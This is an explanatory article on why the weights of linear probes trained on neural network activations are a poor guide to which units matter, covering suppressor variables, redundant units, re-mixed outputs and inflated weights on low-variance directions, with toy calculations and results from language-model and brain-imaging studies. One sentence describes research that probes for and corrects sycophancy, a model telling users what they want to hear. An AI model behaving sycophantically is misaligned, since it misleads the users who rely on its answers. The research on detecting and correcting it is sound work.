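# Why linear probe weights do not show which units matter, and how encoding models can

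## Linear probes and three senses in which a unit can matter

Interpretability research tries to find out what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how the network computes with them. A standard tool is the linear probe, a small linear model that researchers train separately from the network to predict some property of the input from those numbers, such as the grammatical category of a word or the birth year of a person named in the text. If the probe predicts well, the numbers contain information about the property in some form. Many researchers also want to know which of the network's thousands of components carry that information. The size of a component's weight in the probe is not a safe guide to this, although researchers commonly use it to rank components.

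### Units, activations and the simplest probe

A language model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector. The numbers in these vectors are called activations, and a unit is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) call a unit a neuron in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*. A layer of BERT base, an early text model from Google, outputs 768 of them. Some units are neurons in a layer's feed-forward block. Others are dimensions of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its result.

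In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted a probe with a single output to birth years in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They gave the model 8,000 prompts about named people and recorded the residual stream at layer 8, at the last token of each name, which yields 4,096 numbers per person. With every unit and the years centered to have mean zero, the recordings form a matrix X with n = 8,000 rows and d = 4,096 columns, and the probe predicts each centered year as a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆.

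Ordinary least squares (OLS) finds the weights w that minimise the sum of squared errors, ‖Xw − f‖², where f is the list of true years. Ridge regression instead minimises ‖Xw − f‖² + λ‖w‖². The added term, a form of regularisation, penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ. A ridge probe therefore has smaller weights than an OLS probe and somewhat larger errors on the data used for fitting.

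The usual score is the explained variance, R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares around the mean). A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model no better than the mean scores 0. Emneby and colleagues scaled the birth years to variance one, so their mean squared error is roughly 1 − R². When they fitted on 80% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the OLS probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, so its R² fell from about 0.95 to about 0.62. The ridge probe's error went from 0.27 to 0.28. Scores from the fitting data alone would have ranked the two probes in the wrong order, which is why R² means little unless it is measured on held-out inputs.

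### Probes with several outputs

Some properties need more than one number. A probe with k outputs has a d-by-k weight matrix W, with one row per unit and one column per output. For each input, it computes k numbers, the subspace activity Z = XW. The columns of W are directions in activation space, and together they span the probe subspace. Activation orthogonal to this subspace does not affect the probe's output.

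The table shows a toy case with four units and two outputs. The last column gives the probe weight norm, which is the length of each unit's row.

| Unit | Weight, output 1 | Weight, output 2 | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |

For an input with activations (0.2, 1, −2, 0.5), output 1 is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 − 1 = 0.2 and output 2 is 0.8 − 0.8 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Unit 1 has the largest norm, 5, which means that raising unit 1 by one while holding the other three fixed moves the point Z a distance of 5. Units in a real network seldom move alone. The norm also depends on scale. Dividing every activation of unit 1 by ten and refitting by OLS makes its weights ten times as large but leaves the predictions the same. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly from layer to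 layer, and recommend rescaling each neuron to a common variance before any ranking.

The structural probe is the best-known probe with many outputs, and an unusual one. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a language model represents a sentence's parse tree, the diagram that links each word to the words it depends on. Hewitt's account of the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was", although five words separate them, and "store" is four links from "was", although the two are adjacent. The probe is a matrix B (the transpose of W in the notation above) that maps each word's activation vector h to a point in the subspace. Training adjusts B to bring the squared distance between two points, ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,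 as close as possible to the number of links between the two words. The squared distance should therefore be 1 between "chef" and "was", and 4 between "store" and "was". Hewitt and Manning found such a transformation for the language models BERT and ELMo, but not for their baselines.

The subspace represents only distances in the tree, and no column of this W stands for "noun" or "subject". Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) point out in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that these distances don't distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat", because a distance gives neither the type nor the direction of a link. Rotating the subspace can change every entry of W without changing any distance, so a single weight in a structural probe has no meaning of its own. The length of a unit's row, its weight norm, also stays the same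 under rotation, which makes it the obvious candidate for a single importance score per unit.

The distances also reflect more than syntax. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and found them biased towards linking words that are close together in the sentence, though still far more accurate than distances between raw activations. A list of "syntax units" from such a subspace may therefore include units that only track how close words are to each other.

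### Decoding models and encoding models

All of these probes are decoding models, which predict the property from the units. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines a probe more broadly, as a supervised model that relates activations X to features Y, and points out that the mapping can run either way. An encoding model predicts X from Y, where X may be a whole layer or a single unit. A decoder can predict the property perfectly even when most of the variance in the layer has nothing to do with it. An encoder is judged by how much of the activations' variance the property explains, which its R² measures. Ivanova and colleagues recommend choosing the direction to suit the research goal. Testing whether a feature is predictable at all requires a decoder, while an encoder is better for comparing two sets of features as descriptions of a layer. Either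 can help in planning an intervention, an encoder by finding individual units that respond strongly to a feature, and a decoder when the information is spread over the whole layer.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the conclusions depend on whether one predicts features from activations or activations from features. Its decoders recovered who was speaking from the activations of the speech model wav2vec2 with 94.5% accuracy, and which speech sound was being made with 70.3%. These accuracies come from different tasks with different numbers of labels, so they do not show that speaker identity takes up more of the representation. The paper's encoding method uses ridge regression to predict the activations from all the features together, then drops one set of features, refits, and records how much R² falls. This scores every set of features on the same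 scale. It also helps when features are correlated. Most words belong almost exclusively to one grammatical category, so a decoder for category may rely mainly on word identity. An encoder that already includes word identity shows whether adding category improves the prediction.

Neuroscientists have worked this way for longer. In *Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity*, Huth, Lee and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of seven people as they watched two hours of film. They fitted an encoding model to every voxel (the smallest block of tissue the scanner measures), kept the 5,000 out of tens of thousands that it predicted best, and then trained a decoder on only those. They could therefore select voxels without interpreting decoder weights.

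### How probe weights became a ranking of units

People want lists of units for several reasons. One is localisation, which means trying to find where in a model an ability sits. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) looks for units that respond to particular grammatical constructions, and *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probing and pruning to find "value neurons". *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) applies a method from brain imaging, where contrasts between tasks are used to find specialised areas of the cortex, to the units of language models. Another reason is editing. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trains a probe for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and uses the largest weights to choose which neurons to correct. (That probe works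 on the features of a sparse autoencoder, which recodes the activations so that few features are active at once.) A third reason is pruning, which requires knowing which units can safely be deleted.

Ranking by probe weight entered the study of language models mainly through Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, a paper for the 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They studied translation models and a language model of the recurrent kind that preceded today's transformers. They trained a logistic regression, a linear probe for categories, to predict labels such as part of speech from the activations for 20,000 sentences. They chose a linear model because it is easy to explain, reasoning that its weights show how much each neuron matters. For each label, they sorted the neurons by absolute weight and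 selected from the top until the selected neurons held a small percentage of the total weight. They then raised that percentage step by step, adding the newly selected neurons each time, to produce one ranking across all labels. They hoped that such rankings would help to shrink models and to find the neurons responsible for attributes like gender or race. As a check, they silenced all but the top tenth of the neurons, and the probe for English parts of speech still reached 69.8% accuracy, compared with 15.8% when they kept only the bottom tenth.

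Their probe was regularised with the elastic net, which penalises both the absolute size of the weights (the L1 penalty) and their squares (the L2 penalty, as in ridge regression). According to Sajjad and colleagues, Radford and colleagues had ranked neurons with L1 alone, which drives most weights to zero and leaves a few specialised neurons, while Lakretz and colleagues used L2, which spreads weight over groups of correlated neurons. Different penalties rank the same network's neurons differently, so the ranking depends on the penalty as well as the network. Ranking neurons by the weights of an OLS probe uses the same method without the penalty.

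### What "important" can mean

A unit can matter for a property in at least three senses, and it can matter in one sense but not in another. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) defines two of them exactly. A unit is relevant for encoding if its activity, considered on its own, depends statistically on the property. It is relevant for decoding if its activity still depends on the property given the activity of all the other units, so that the best possible decoder would get worse without it. A unit matters in a third, causal sense if the network itself uses it for the property.

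The three senses can give different answers even with only two units. Let the property f be +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, equally often. Unit A equals f plus noise of variance 1, and unit B equals A plus further noise of variance 2. The property explains half the variance of A and a quarter of the variance of B. The best linear decoder is A/2, which gives B a weight of zero because B contains no information about f beyond what A contains. Suppose the next layer takes input only from B. Ranking by probe weight then puts A above B, even though only B affects the output. Conversely, a unit unrelated to the property can get a large probe weight because it cancels noise in other units.

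Probe weights only partly measure what the decoder needs. Deleting unit j from an OLS probe and refitting raises the sum of squared errors on the fitting data by n‖wⱼ‖²sⱼ², where ‖wⱼ‖ is the weight norm and sⱼ² is the part of the unit's variance that no weighted sum of the other units predicts. Suppose the other units predict unit 1 of the toy probe almost perfectly, so that its s² is 0.0001. Its weight norm is 5, but deleting it raises the squared error by only 0.0025 per input. Unit 3 has a weight norm of 0.5, and if its s² is 1, deleting it raises the squared error by 0.25 per input, a hundred times as much.

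A unit whose activation depends on a property may be responding to the property itself or to something correlated with it. If an experimenter sets the property at random, a unit that varies with it must be responding to it, because a language model receives its input before it computes any activation. In ordinary text, the property is correlated with others, as grammatical category is with word identity, so the dependence alone does not show which of them drives the unit.

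Only an intervention, in which one changes the activity and observes the output, can show whether the network uses a unit. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the information a representation encodes overlaps with the information the model uses but is not identical to it. For example, Emneby and colleagues replaced the component of the activation along the birth-year OLS probe's direction with its value from a person born in another decade, and the model's predictions barely changed.

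Interventions can also understate or overstate a unit's importance. In the network studied in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), disabling a unit that distinguishes function words from content words barely changed the next-word predictions, because many other units carried the same feature. Little damage from removing one unit is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that setting units to zero can push a network into states it never normally enters, so the damage may not reflect what those units do.

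The available tools divide over these questions as follows.

| Tool | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| R² or accuracy of a probe | Whether the layer as a whole carries the property; nothing about single units |
| Probe weight norm | How far the probe's output moves if one unit moves alone; by itself, none of the three questions |
| Refitting the probe without a unit | Whether the decoder needs the unit, given the others |
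| Activation pattern (how each unit changes when the decoded quantity changes) | Whether the unit varies with that quantity, and in which direction |
| Encoding model of a single unit | How much of the unit's variance goes with the property, or with the subspace activity |
| Variance partitioning (splitting a unit's R² between competing predictors) | How much of that variance goes with one subspace and not with its rivals |
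| Ablation (removing or fixing the activity of units or of a subspace) | Whether the network uses them, subject to redundancy and to damage from unnatural activations |

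## How units that carry no information get large weights

Suppose a layer has three units, and a researcher wants to read out a signal s with variance 1. The layer also responds to a nuisance d, such as the position of a token in the text, that is independent of s and has variance 4. Unit 1 responds to both, so x₁ = s + d. Unit 2 responds only to the nuisance, so x₂ = d. Unit 3 is an exact copy of unit 1.

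A probe on unit 1 alone has a best weight of 0.2 and an R² of only 0.2, because four fifths of the unit's variance is nuisance. A probe on unit 2 alone has an R² of 0, because unit 2 is independent of s. But subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 removes the nuisance: x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s. The weights (1, −1, 0) therefore recover the signal exactly. Ranking the units by absolute weight ties unit 2 with unit 1 and puts unit 3 last, although unit 3 carries exactly as much of the signal as unit 1.

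Statisticians call a variable like unit 2 a suppressor, because it suppresses noise in other variables. Its weight reflects a real contribution to decoding, since the probe's R² falls from 1 to 0.2 without unit 2. But the weight does not show that unit 2 varies with s.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) cites several definitions of "suppressor" from 1941 onwards that partly contradict one another. It instead defines a suppressor causally, as a variable connected to the target through a collider, which is a variable that two others both influence. Unit 1 is a collider here, since s and d both feed into it. The value of d alone gives no information about s, but if unit 1 is known to be 3, then d = 1 implies s = 2. A probe with access to both units uses this dependence.

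### Why each weight depends on all the other units

Setting the derivative of the OLS error ‖XW − F‖² with respect to W to zero gives XᵀXW = XᵀF. Dividing both sides by n turns XᵀX into Σ, the covariance matrix of the units, and XᵀF into the covariance of the units with the labels. If Σ has an inverse, the weights are

W = Σ⁻¹ Cov(X, F).

Each row of Cov(X, F) depends on one unit alone. For units 1 and 2 of the example it is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only unit 1 varies with s. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ then mixes the rows. Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), so its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1.25), and multiplying the inverse by (1, 0) gives the weights (1, −1). Unit 2's whole weight comes from an off-diagonal entry of the inverse, which is nonzero because the two units are correlated.

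There is an equivalent way to compute a single weight that makes this easier to see. Predict unit j from all the other units, subtract the prediction, and call the remainder rⱼ. The weight of unit j is then Cov(rⱼ, f) / Var(rⱼ). The best prediction of unit 2 from unit 1 is 0.8x₁, so

r₂ = d − 0.8(s + d) = 0.2d − 0.8s.

The subtraction puts s into the remainder with a minus sign, even though unit 2 does not contain s. The remainder's covariance with s is −0.8 and its variance is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 = 0.8, so the weight is −0.8 / 0.8 = −1.

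Adding or removing a correlated unit changes these remainders and therefore the weights. Unit 1 has a weight of 1 when the probe includes unit 2 and 0.2 when it does not, although nothing about unit 1 has changed. Each weight depends on its own unit alone only when the units are uncorrelated. The same applies to probes for categories. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) note in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that the weights of linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, are the inverse covariance times the difference between the class means.

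### Redundant units and cancelling weights

Adding unit 3 makes the covariance matrix singular (it has no inverse), so OLS no longer has a unique solution. Any weights with w₁ + w₃ = 1 and w₂ = −1 recover s exactly, because w₁(s + d) + w₃(s + d) − d = s. The weights (10, −1, −9) do as well as (1, −1, 0), but they give the two identical units the largest weights, with opposite signs. The contributions of these two units nearly cancel, but someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that one unit responds to the presence of the signal and the other to its absence. Real units are seldom exact copies, so OLS usually has a unique solution, but chance differences between near-copies can still give them large weights of opposite sign.

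A penalty narrows the choice of weights. In the table, the penalty is added to the mean squared error, so the ridge strength is λ/n in the earlier notation.

| Method | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ridge, strength 1 | 0.22 | −0.35 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Ridge, strength 4 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| L1, strength 0.4 (one of many solutions) | 0.6 | −0.55 | 0 | 0.83 |

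Software based on the pseudo-inverse returns the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. This solution splits the weight equally between the two copies. Unit 2 has no copy, so its weight is not split, and the only unit without information about s has a weight twice as large in magnitude as the others. With ten copies of unit 1, each would get 0.1 and unit 2 would still get −1, so units look less important when a network spreads a signal over more of them.

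Ridge regression keeps the equal split and shrinks all the weights. Unit 2's weight is 8/(4 + λ/n) times the size of unit 1's, so the suppressor has a larger weight than either informative unit until λ/n reaches 4, by which point R² has fallen to 0.32. Under a much heavier penalty, the weights become nearly proportional to the covariances (1, 0, 1) and rank the units correctly, but R² is close to zero, so a researcher who tunes λ for accuracy would never pick such a penalty here.

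The L1 penalty produces misleading weights in another way. The absolute weights in (1, −1, 0) and (0.5, −1, 0.5) both add up to 2, so the penalty does not separate these solutions, and the result depends on the fitting algorithm. If unit 3's activations were 1% larger than unit 1's, all the shared weight would go to unit 3, and unit 1 would look irrelevant because of a trivial difference in scale. The penalty also fails to remove the suppressor, unit 2, which keeps a non-zero weight until the penalty is strong enough to bring R² down to 0.16, less than an unpenalised probe gets from unit 1 alone. Adding a squared penalty, as in the elastic net that Dalvi and colleagues used, restores the equal split between the copies, but with light penalties unit 2 then has the largest weight again.

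### Re-mixing the outputs of a probe

Probes with several outputs have a further ambiguity. Replace the k outputs Z = XW with k mixtures of them, ZR, where R is any invertible k-by-k matrix. The new weights are WR. Their columns span the same subspace as before, and multiplying by R⁻¹ restores the old outputs, so the probe contains the same information. But row j changes from wⱼ to wⱼR, and its squared length from wⱼwⱼᵀ to wⱼRRᵀwⱼᵀ. These agree for every possible row only if RRᵀ is the identity matrix, which makes R a rotation or a reflection. (Multiplying all outputs by one constant changes the norms but not their order.)

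Suppose the probe in the example has a second output that decodes the nuisance d. The minimum-norm weights for d are (0, 1, 0). The table gives each unit's weight norm for four versions of this probe, all with the same subspace.

| Outputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and d | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| (s + d)/√2 and (d − s)/√2, a rotation | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| s + d and d | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
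| s + d and s + d/2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Unit 2 goes from first place to last without any change in the subspace. This can easily happen in practice because OLS weights are linear in the labels. Two researchers who code the same labels differently will get re-mixed outputs and possibly different rankings. Structural probes avoid the problem because the tree distances fix everything except rotations and reflections. For other probes, one can replace the columns of W with an orthonormal basis (perpendicular vectors of length one) of the same subspace, since any two such bases differ only by a rotation or reflection. This doesn't help with suppressors, though. With a single output, for example, it only rescales the weights, so their order stays the same.

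Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, warn neuroscientists about the same ambiguity in encoding models. When a set of features predicts a brain response, many other sets that span the same space would predict it equally well, so the prediction does not show that the brain encodes those particular features. They use Diedrichsen's term "feature fallacy" for the inference that it does. A ridge penalty reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it, because infinitely many feature sets still make identical predictions under the penalty.

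### Suppressors in brain data and in benchmarks

The warning about decoder weights also comes largely from brain imaging, where neighbouring voxels share much of their noise. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe three cases with two voxels. If only one voxel carries signal and the noise is independent, the decoder weights identify it. If both carry the same signal, the weights often identify both, but an L1-penalised decoder may select one arbitrarily. If only one carries signal and the noise is correlated, the decoder gives the uninformative voxel a negative weight, while testing each voxel separately still identifies the informative one. They conclude that a weight reflects what a predictor contributes given the rest of the model. Their simple remedy is to interpret the model's accuracy rather than its weights, which is safe but of limited use to someone who wants a list of units.

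Single neurons can have correlated noise too. According to *Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons*, cells whose own firing rates carry no information about a variable can still affect how a population represents it, if their activity is correlated with that of other cells. In pairs made up of one neuron that responds to picture categories and one whose firing is tied to brain rhythms, the two spike counts rose and fell together on average, both in the hippocampus (162 pairs) and in the amygdala (892 pairs). A suppressor needs this kind of shared fluctuation, but the correlation does not show how much weight a decoder would give these cells.

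Stefan Haufe's group in Berlin described this problem for brain imaging in 2014 and has since measured it on artificial data where it is known which features matter. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, count a feature as important only if it depends statistically on the target. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Each image had 8 by 8 pixels and belonged to one of two classes. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, independent of the class, affected the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. The upper right corner therefore corresponds to unit 2.

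They then fitted logistic regression without regularisation. At the strongest signal it classified held-out images almost perfectly, but its weights still gave significant importance to the upper right corner. Many popular explanation methods did the same. One of them, permutation importance, shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much worse the predictions become. It gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, which contained signal and no distractor. The activation pattern, by contrast, gave little importance to the right half of the image.

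A companion paper gives the size of the effect. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider two features, of which only the first depends on the class. The noise in the features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. For the best possible classifier, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight is

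w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂.

The suppressor gets a nonzero weight whenever c is not zero. In the running example, s₁ = s₂ = 2 and c = 1, so the ratio is −1. With equal noise and c = 0.1, the suppressor would get only a tenth of the informative feature's weight, too little to matter in most rankings. But if the suppressor has little variance, even a moderate correlation can give it a large weight. The paper's example has c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, which makes the suppressor's weight more than twice the informative feature's. Keeping only the top-ranked features therefore does not help, because the suppressor can be at the top.

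Whitening the features first, which means removing the correlations that cause the problem, is not a reliable fix. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compared several whitening methods on this two-feature problem with c = 0.8, and only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence from the optimal classifier. A more flexible probe does not solve the problem either. Gjølbye and colleagues constructed a case with x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁ and s₂ are independent signals and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The optimal classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), so it has to use x₃ to cancel the nuisance d in both x₁ and x₂. Three standard explanation methods, including the plain gradient, gave x₃ substantial importance.

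These false positives cause problems when someone acts on them. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that methods which credit suppressors will systematically point to false causes and to interventions that cannot work. In the running example, someone who tried to change s by editing unit 2, because of its weight, would be changing a unit that carries only d.

### How common the problem is

All of this shows that suppressors can dominate a ranking, but not that they usually do. Wilming and colleagues say that the effect is hard to estimate in practice and may differ considerably between domains.

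Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that the original demonstrations relied on special cases with weak signals. To see what happens with realistic noise, they took five minutes of resting activity from electrodes in one epilepsy patient's brain, kept the 38 good channels, and divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions. They then added an artificial signal to some channels in one condition, so they knew which channels were informative. They varied the signal from one to eight times the size of the noise, and the number of channels carrying it from 2 to 38.

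They trained two regularised classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest gap between two classes, and a sparse method that weights whole channels. Both gave weight to some channels without signal, but only when the signal was weak. In most settings, these channels were unlikely to be among the ten with the highest weights, especially if the signal was strong and spread over many channels. For the SVM, the cosine between the weights and the true signal, where 1 means the same direction, averaged 0.66, and 0.84 after averaging within channels. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

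This result fairly corrects the idea that weights are always meaningless, but several features of the design favour it. When most channels carry signal, few can be false positives. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also did not vary the noise correlation between channels, which determines a suppressor's weight through c in the formula above. The classifier matters as well. If the signal is much larger than the noise, cancelling the noise barely widens the gap between two classes, so an SVM gives a suppressor little weight. This probably explains why the false positives disappeared at high signal strengths. With OLS, however, if unit 1 were 10s + d, the weights on units 1 and 2 would be 0.1 and −0.1, and the suppressor would still rank level with the informative unit. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty also keeps this ratio the same at any signal strength.

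A probe can be highly accurate even when the signal is weak. In the benchmark by Wilming, Budding and colleagues, the classifier was nearly perfect when the signal made up only 0.08 of the mixture and the distractor and noise made up 0.46 each, partly because it cancelled the distractor. Weights are therefore a reasonable guide when individual units respond strongly to the property and share little noise, and the probe is a regularised classifier such as an SVM. They are a poor guide when each unit carries a little signal and a lot of shared variation, especially if the probe is fitted without regularisation.

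Language models seem closer to the second situation. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded activations while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reasoned step by step, and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer at once. They rescaled the units and trained 150 probes with an L2 penalty to predict whether inserting an activation would produce the correct answer. The probes' weights pointed in quite a different direction from the difference between the two classes. The median cosine between the weights and the activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, while the pattern and the difference between the class means were almost identical, at 0.99. The weights also varied more than the patterns with the choice of training questions. Among five versions of each probe fitted on different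 subsets, the weights of the two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

Suppressors may not account for all of that gap. Mehrafarin and Konstas converted the weights back to the units' original scales before comparing them, so differences in variance between units would lower the cosine even if no two units were correlated. Redundant units would lower it too. Whatever the causes, the weights poorly described which units differed between the classes, even though the probes were penalised, trained on standardised activations, and fitted with more care than many probes used to rank units.

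## Outlier weight norms in probes fitted without regularisation

Without a penalty, a probe can also give very large weights to units that, unlike suppressor units, add almost nothing to its predictions. The large weights come from directions in activation space along which the activations barely vary.

The effect is easiest to see in the layer's principal components. These are perpendicular directions, as many as there are units, along which the coordinates of the activations are uncorrelated. They are ordered from largest variance to smallest.

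### The weight on one component

Let z be the coordinate along one component, with standard deviation σ, and let f be the centered target. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, no term in the squared error mixes the weights of two components, so one can find each weight separately. The weight w on this component minimises Σ(wz − f)² + λw². Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives the formula that Emneby and colleagues start from:

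w = Cov(z, f) / (σ² + λ/n).

OLS is the case λ = 0, in which the divisor is the variance alone.

Now suppose that z has nothing to do with f. In a finite sample their covariance is still not exactly zero. It is an average of n products that each have mean zero, so its typical size is σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Dividing by σ² gives the typical OLS weight on a component that contains only noise:

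σ_f / (σ√n).

This grows without limit as σ shrinks. The table works it out for 8,000 inputs and a target with standard deviation 1.

| Standard deviation of the component | OLS weight | Ridge weight, λ = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 0.001 |

With λ = 80, λ/n is 0.01. That is negligible next to a variance of 1 but ten thousand times a variance of 0.000001, so the penalty barely changes the first row and shrinks the last almost to zero.

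The large OLS weights don't improve accuracy. In every row, the weight times the standard deviation is 0.011, so each useless component explains about 1/8,000 of the target's variance in the fitting data, whether its weight is 0.011 or 11. But these small gains add up, and with 4,096 components and 8,000 inputs, an OLS probe would explain about half the variance of random labels.

More data reduces the noise in the weights only slowly. The probes in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) had between 280 and 600 training examples per dimension, enough that a probe fitted to random labels would have an R² below 0.4%. Yet even with 800,000 inputs, noise would add about 1 to the weight of a component with standard deviation 0.001.

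(The formula is a slight overestimate. Strictly, σ_f should be the standard deviation of the part of the target that no linear probe could predict. The dependence on σ is the same.)

### From components to units

Emneby and colleagues analyse directions and do not rank units, but some further algebra carries the result over. A unit's weight is a sum over all components, in which each component's weight is multiplied by the unit's loading, meaning the unit's entry in that component's direction vector. A unit with even a moderate loading on a very quiet component therefore gets a large weight. Adding up the noise from all components gives a typical weight for unit j of

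σ_f / (s_j√n),

where s_j² is again the part of the unit's variance that the other units do not predict. The unit's total variance does not appear. A unit can vary a great deal and still get an outlier weight, provided that the other units predict it almost perfectly.

In this example, three units are unrelated to the target, and each has standard deviation 1. Unit 3 is independent of the other two. Units 1 and 2 are near-copies, so the component (x₁ − x₂)/√2 has a standard deviation of 0.001. This component gets a noise weight of about 11, and units 1 and 2 have loadings of 1/√2 and −1/√2 on it.

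| Unit | Typical size of OLS weight | Typical size of ridge weight, λ = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 7.9, opposite sign | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The OLS ranking scores units 1 and 2 about 700 times higher than unit 3, although all three are worthless. Deleting either unit 1 or unit 3 and refitting would raise the squared error by about 1/8,000 per input.

This inflation remains in a probe with many outputs. The factor 1/s_j depends only on the activations, so the same units get inflated weights in every column of W, and all of these weights contribute to the units' norms across columns.

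### Probes that decode but do not steer

Directions along which activations vary little would do little harm if the network used them. Emneby and colleagues tested whether two networks did so by changing the activations along the probe's directions and checking whether the output changed as expected.

One network was a toy transformer with four layers and 64 units per layer, which Shai and colleagues had trained on the output of a hidden Markov model. This model moves at random between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a network has to track how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. These probabilities are called the belief state, and Shai and colleagues had shown that a linear probe recovers them almost perfectly. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighting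 each by its probability, so there was no sampling noise. They then edited the activations so that the probe would read out a different belief state, and compared the network's next-symbol predictions with those that the new belief state implies.

The other model was Llama-2-7B, tested with the swap of birth-year components between people described earlier. If the model uses the probe's birth-year direction, its predicted decade should change to that of the person who supplied the new value.

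For comparison, they ran Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds directions by gradient descent on the outcome of the intervention. All losses in the table are mean squared errors, and the probe loss is measured on the fitting data. The ridge rows show results for the penalty with the lowest intervention loss.

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
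|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | OLS | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the OLS probe has the lowest probe loss and the highest intervention loss. On Llama, its intervention loss is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes decode worse, but they steer almost as well as DAS and lie much closer to it than the OLS probe does, although their weights were fitted only to decode.

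Very large weights help explain why the OLS interventions fail. With such weights, a tiny movement along the probe's direction is enough to change its reading, so an edit that produces the desired reading hardly changes the activation. The Llama result has a similar limit, because swapping values between people tests only the variation that occurs naturally along the direction. That variation does not affect the predicted decade, but a much larger change might.

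Emneby and colleagues also found that, in the toy network, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 0.915 of the OLS probe's squared weight. A component's contribution to the probe's output depends on its squared weight times its variance, so this one contributes practically nothing even to the decoding. Its standard deviation of about a billionth may be little more than rounding error, though Emneby and colleagues leave open why such components covary with the belief state.

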